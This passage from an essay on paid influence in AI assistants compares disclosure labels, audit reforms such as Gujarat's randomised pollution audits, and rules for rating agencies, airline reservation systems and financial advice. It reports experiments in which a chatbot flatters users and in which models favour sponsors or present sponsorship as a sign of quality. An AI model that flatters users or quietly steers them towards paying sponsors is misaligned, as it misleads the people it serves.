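But warning users about a chatbot's behavior doesn't always protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real personal conflict. Those who saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less, but they were no less convinced that they were right and no more willing to repair the conflict. Unlike the political notice, which described the chatbot's instructions, the banner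 described only something that might happen. Flattery may also work by making people feel understood, and the warning did not change that feeling.

Buying a book also differs from forming a political opinion, because it is easier to look for flaws in an argument for a tax than in a description of an unfamiliar novel. The sponsored books were as good on average as the others, so a reader who noticed the label could sensibly pick one anyway. Ignoring a label is more worrying when the sponsored product is an expensive loan, but neither experiment tested a choice with such serious consequences.

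Familiarity may also matter. People see "Sponsored" labels every day and may have learned to ignore them, while a card quoting a chatbot's secret instructions is new. Each experiment covered a single session, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their notice may lose some of its effect as people get used to it.

Neither experiment tested whether companies would respond to disclosure by making their assistants more persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about which notice people saw. In Salvi's experiment, the labels barely changed how the models described the books, although the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A shop that kept the assistant that sold the most with the notice in place would get much the same result as strategic exaggeration, even if nobody felt that disclosure gave them permission to mislead.

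### Four kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean several different things. The table applies four of them to an assistant that recommends mattresses made by Alba, the invented company from the earlier examples.

| Kind of disclosure | What people would learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling an advertisement | This Alba mattress is sponsored | Tested with AI; no clear effect on book choices, and many people overlooked a small link |
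| Naming the payer | Alba pays the shop $60 for each mattress it sells | Tested mainly with human advisers, by disclosing how they earned money; sometimes helped and sometimes backfired |
| Revealing the instruction | The assistant has instructions to persuade customers to buy Alba | Tested with AI on political opinions, where it halved the effect; not tested in these shopping experiments |
| Publishing income by source | Commissions provide 12 percent of the shop's income | Not tested in any of these experiments |

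The most useful next experiment would give Salvi's shoppers a notice like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. If the notice worked, users would still depend on the operator to show them the real instructions, since many models don't mention sponsorship unless asked to. Even an honest notice would not reveal a bias the model had learned in training.

Published income figures would do little for someone choosing a mattress, because a company's total commissions don't show whether a particular recommendation is biased. The figures could help researchers and regulators decide where to look. India's disclosure rule for rating agencies, for example, made Baghai and Becker's study possible. Disclosure can also influence the company that has to make it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on health and safety warnings which found that, when the warnings helped, it was more often because companies changed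 their behaviour than because customers did. An experiment that measured only what users chose would miss both effects.

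## Whether rules and independent checks have reduced bias

Disclosure leaves users to protect themselves from bias. Regulators can also reduce what an adviser gains from bias, or make the adviser more likely to get caught. The best test of this comes from factories in India, where researchers compared paid auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

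Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, as a bond issuer chooses and pays a rating agency. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable.

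*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random used a new four-part system, while 240 others stayed on the old one.

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants on the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
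3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants on the old system to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

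Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants on the new one, so their honesty depended on how the system chose, paid and checked them, not just on the type of firm.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. A few extreme readings at plants on the old system enlarged the estimate, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11.

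Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has a say. The plants pay a fixed price.

### Why the four parts worked together

In the condition for deliberate bias, random assignment and fixed pay reduce c, the extra income from a false report. Rechecks raise p, the chance of getting caught, and pay for accuracy works like a small penalty, L. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test these changes separately, so every plant on the new system got all of them, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

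They also argue that some parts would do little alone. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little might still invent readings, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks could take a bribe. Rechecks would be weaker if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep getting work.

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy made them more honest. Reported pollution at the plants on the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began. The other plants showed no such jump. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing of the payments, and something else could have changed at the same time.

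### Keeping salespeople away from rating analysts

Regulators have tried much less with rating agencies. The SEC (2025) reports that issuers still choose and pay the agency in the main business model, and that concern about ratings shopping continues. However, rules the SEC adopted in 2014 bar anyone who takes part in sales from also taking part in deciding a rating.

A case against S&P shows how the rule works. In 2017 an issuer hired S&P to rate a mortgage security, and S&P's analysts gave it preliminary feedback that turned out to contain a calculation error. Over five days, S&P's sales staff pressed the analysts to keep the rating in line with that feedback. The sales staff sent their emails through the compliance department, as company policy required, but the SEC (2022) still found that they had participated in the rating. S&P reported the matter itself and paid a $2.5 million penalty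 without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC order, an agency breaks this rule even if the salesperson's efforts don't affect the rating. The regulator therefore doesn't have to prove what the rating would have been without the pressure, which is the hardest part of showing bias. But it does need records, and in September 2024 six agencies, including S&P, Moody's and Fitch, settled SEC charges that they had failed to keep electronic messages about ratings.

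Congress has barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, which leaves a large gap in the rule. Examiners can check whether an agency follows its own procedures, but they don't judge whether those procedures produce good ratings, so an agency could faithfully apply a method that inflates issuers' ratings.

### Attempts to bring in other agencies

The SEC also tried to make it easier for one agency to check another's work. When a bank hires an agency to rate a structured bond, a rule adopted in 2009 lets other agencies get the same data at the same time, according to the SEC. Another agency could then publish an unsolicited rating and expose the hired agency's rating if it was too generous.

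After ten years there was little evidence that any agency had published an unsolicited rating under the program, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Seeks Input on Ways to Improve Rules for Credit Rating Agencies* reports that in February 2020 the head of the SEC's ratings office was asking the public for ideas about the rule. Agencies probably hold back because nobody pays them for unsolicited ratings, and publishing one might annoy a bank they hope to win as a client.

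Under the Franken amendment, the agency would have been paid, but the bank would not have chosen it. On December 18, 2012, the SEC sent Congress the required study. According to the law firm Orrick, the study compared an assignment system with changes to the data rule and other ways of paying agencies, and recommended holding a roundtable. Chapman notes that the roundtable took place in May 2013, and the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page lists a panel on other alternatives to letting issuers choose and pay. The SEC did not then create an assignment system, so the idea remains untested in American ratings.

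A 2013 European Union regulation generally requires issuers of re-securitisations, which are bonds backed by other structured bonds, to change rating agencies after four years. The market for these bonds had nearly disappeared after the financial crisis, so the rule has applied to few deals. Issuers also still choose the next agency, which gives every agency a reason to seem lenient. Auditors in Gujarat's old system filed false reports despite a three-year rotation limit.

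### Tougher penalties for rating agencies

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 also made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies over bad ratings and for the SEC to punish them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang) compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the act and found that they had become stricter but no more informative.

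Allowing for differences between companies, the odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. If 30 percent of bonds had been junk before, about 34 percent would be junk afterwards. The odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. This measure is harsh, since most bonds that deserve a junk rating do not default in any given year.

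Market prices provide better evidence. Before the act, a downgrade lowered the price of a company's bonds by an average of 1.02 percent and its shares by 2.46 percent. Afterwards, the average falls were 0.65 percent and 1.25 percent, so investors seem to have learned less from each downgrade.

Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves. An agency that gives a good rating to a company that then defaults may face a lawsuit, but investors rarely sue over a junk rating on a company that survives. The economy was also recovering from a deep recession, which makes these years hard to compare, but the results held when the researchers controlled for economic conditions. The results were stronger in industries where Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

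Unduly strict ratings can harm the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Dodd-Frank Act, compared with similar unrated companies. Another part of the act made agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and the market for asset-backed securities froze. The SEC then suspended its requirement that the documents for those securities include ratings.

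Dodd-Frank had a more encouraging effect where it reduced the role of ratings in regulation, as White had recommended. *The Game Changer* (2021) studies companies near the boundary between junk and investment grade. Before the act, these companies often bought a third rating, typically from Fitch. Afterward they were less likely to buy one, and when S&P and Moody's disagreed, a third rating had much less effect on a company's borrowing costs.

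### Ratings after the settlements

The American government also reached settlements with S&P, for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's, for $864 million in 2017, over their ratings of structured debt before the crisis. Both agencies renewed their commitments to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana's *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* tested whether the 2015 settlement changed how the agencies treated their clients.

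One study examined loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. Disney, for example, had a $2.25 billion credit line on which a downgrade from A+ to A cost nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could cost up to $225,000 a year. Agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when it would have to pay more, a cost that an impartial agency would ignore. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade lowered the chance of one by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or about 25% of the average rate.

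Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that this favouritism weakened after S&P settled. Their data end in December 2016, less than two years later and just before Moody's settled, so a slower change might not show up in them. But the favouritism had stayed much the same since 2001, through the financial crisis and the passage of Dodd-Frank.

Agencies can become stricter overall and still favour some clients. Suppose two companies deserve a BBB rating, but a downgrade would be expensive for only one of them. An agency rates that company BBB+ and the other BBB. To avoid new penalties, it then lowers both ratings by a notch, to BBB and BBB−. The average rating is now too low instead of too high, but the favoured company is still rated a notch above the other. A regulator that looked only at average ratings would miss this bias.

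### Airline reservation systems

Airline reservation systems resemble AI assistants more than credit ratings do, because they ranked many options in response to each query. In the early 1980s, most U.S. travel agents searched for flights on systems owned by airlines, chiefly American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. The owners listed their own flights ahead of competitors', and agents made most of their bookings from the first screen.

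In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, barred computer reservation systems from ranking flights by airline, so a system could no longer simply list its owner's flights first. Each system had to apply the same criteria to every airline and reveal those criteria on request.

Airlines then learned to exploit the permitted criteria. Displays often ranked connections on one airline above connections between two airlines. Partner airlines therefore sold each other's flights under a shared code, so that a trip on both looked like a trip on one. The same flight could also appear several times under different codes and push competitors off the first screen.

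The US rules ended in 2004, by which time the country's airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems. Sabre no longer had an airline to favour, but in January 2011 it changed its ranking to make American Airlines' flights harder to find, because of a commercial dispute over how the airline sold its tickets.

### LendEDU's rankings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has already brought a case over paid recommendations presented as independent. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans and other financial products and told readers that payment did not affect its rankings. In February 2020 the FTC alleged that the company had sold lenders higher positions and better ratings. LendEDU and its managers agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop making such claims.

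Under American law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. The FTC therefore did not have to show that any reader had chosen a worse loan. The same rule makes public promises, such as OpenAI's promise of answer independence, useful to a regulator. If advertisers' money did influence ChatGPT's answers, the promise would be false even if nobody at OpenAI had intended that influence.

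But the penalty may be small. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main method of making companies repay money in such cases. The agency can still seek money in other ways, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has also broken a specific rule. L in the condition for deliberate bias may therefore be close to zero for a first offence.

### Britain's ban on commissions

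Britain went further with financial advice. From December 31, 2012, it barred advisers from taking commissions from investment companies for recommending their products to ordinary investors. Advisers had to agree on a fee with the client instead, which removed much of the reason to recommend whichever fund paid the highest commission.

A 2014 review for Britain's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions, as we would expect if commissions had been biasing the advice. But Britain raised the qualifications advisers needed at the same time, so, as in Gujarat, we can't credit the whole change to one part of the reform.

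The ban seems to have made advice harder to get for people with modest savings. A 2016 government and FCA review reported that the share of investment products sold without advice had risen from about 40 percent to about two thirds in three years. The share of advice firms that wanted clients to have at least £100,000 to invest rose from 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. Some banks had other reasons to stop giving advice, including the cost of past mis-selling.

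Small savers might lose out if clients have to pay for advice directly instead of through commission. Suppose that advising a client costs £1,000. A 3 percent commission brings in £300 from someone investing £10,000 and £6,000 from someone investing £200,000, so the richer client covers the loss on the poorer one. If each client has to pay the £1,000 directly, the fee is a tenth of the smaller saver's money, and they may well go without advice.

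AI assistants should have less of this problem, because an answer costs far less than an hour with a financial adviser. Banning commissions for loan recommendations would still cost a free assistant some income, but would probably not make the advice unaffordable.

### Laws that cover paid influence in assistants

The laws that now apply to paid influence in an AI assistant mostly concern deception and labelling.

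| Law | Main requirement | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (United States) | Companies must not mislead consumers about things that matter to their choices | Covers false promises of independence, and probably paid recommendations that look impartial |
| California's bot law, since 2019 | A business must not deceive people about whether they are dealing with a bot in order to sell them something | No duty to name a sponsor |
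| EU AI Act, Article 50, since August 2, 2026 | Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | No duty to name a sponsor |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended from 2022 | Traders must disclose ads and payments for a higher ranking in search results | Covers rankings whatever the technology, but it is less clear when a conversational answer counts as a search result |
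| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms must label ads and say who is behind them | May not cover a private chat, because an "online platform" is a service that shares users' content with the public |

Article 50's main transparency duty for chatbots is to provide the notice that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Another part of the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover an assistant that pushed desperate people into ruinous loans, but probably not one that sold people overpriced mattresses.

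The European rule on paid rankings comes closest to addressing the problem. It can cover indirect payments, such as a higher commission in return for a better position. But it applies only to payment for a ranking, so it would not cover a model that learned from sales data to favour certain products if no seller paid for that. None of the requirements in the table obliges a provider to let an outside auditor test for such a bias.

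### Which remedies would work for an assistant

An AI assistant answers millions of different questions, so it has no single rating for a board to reassign, but a board could still choose the assistant's auditor. Following the model of the Gujarat trial, providers could pay a fixed fee into a pool, the board could pick the auditor at random, and a second auditor could repeat some of the tests.

An auditor can estimate how often an AI assistant favours a sponsor by checking a random sample of its answers, even if it gives a very large number of them. If 2 percent of 10,000 randomly chosen loan recommendations favour a sponsor's more expensive loan, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, whether the assistant gives a million such recommendations or a billion. The auditor would need a separate sample for each subject, because a result for loans would be weak evidence about mattress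 recommendations.

An equivalent of the colleges' measurements is harder to find. An auditor can calculate which of two similar loans costs less, but cannot measure which sofa someone should buy. For questions like that, the auditor would have to compare the assistant's answers with and without the commercial arrangement, which requires the provider's cooperation. The tests should also look like ordinary use. Gujarat's plants knew when their regular auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, but the colleges arrived unannounced.

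The rule separating sales from analysis would transfer well to AI assistants. A law could bar anyone with an advertising target from helping choose an assistant's training data, its ranking criteria or the version the company releases. It could also require the company to record those decisions. As in the S&P case, a regulator could then punish interference without proving that it had changed an answer. The law should also restrict the use of advertising income in training.

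A rule like the one for airline systems could work where an assistant ranks flights, loans or products before it writes an answer. The provider could not use payment as a criterion and would have to give its criteria to an auditor, who would also need to check their effects in practice. For example, a provider that earns commissions from shops with fast delivery could give delivery speed too much weight and still apply the same criteria to every shop. The rule would not cover how the assistant describes the options, which can also steer the user.

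It would be better to penalise AI providers when their assistants treat sponsors differently from similar companies that don't pay than to fine them whenever a recommended product turns out badly. A provider facing such fines might protect itself as the rating agencies did, by attaching warnings to everything or refusing to recommend anything. Extra caution towards everyone would not reduce a difference in how the assistant treats sponsors and other companies.

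Commission bans are easiest to justify for loans, insurance and investments, where one bad recommendation can cost a user far more than the provider earns from it. Giving competitors or researchers access to a provider's data could also help, but the failure of the SEC's data rule suggests that somebody would have to pay them to use it.

Shops' own AI assistants are too numerous to audit one by one, but many run on models from a few large providers. An auditor could therefore test how each model responds when an operator tells it to favour a sponsor, as Wu and colleagues did with flights and loans. If the provider then trained the model to refuse the most harmful of those instructions, this could protect the customers of every shop that used the model.
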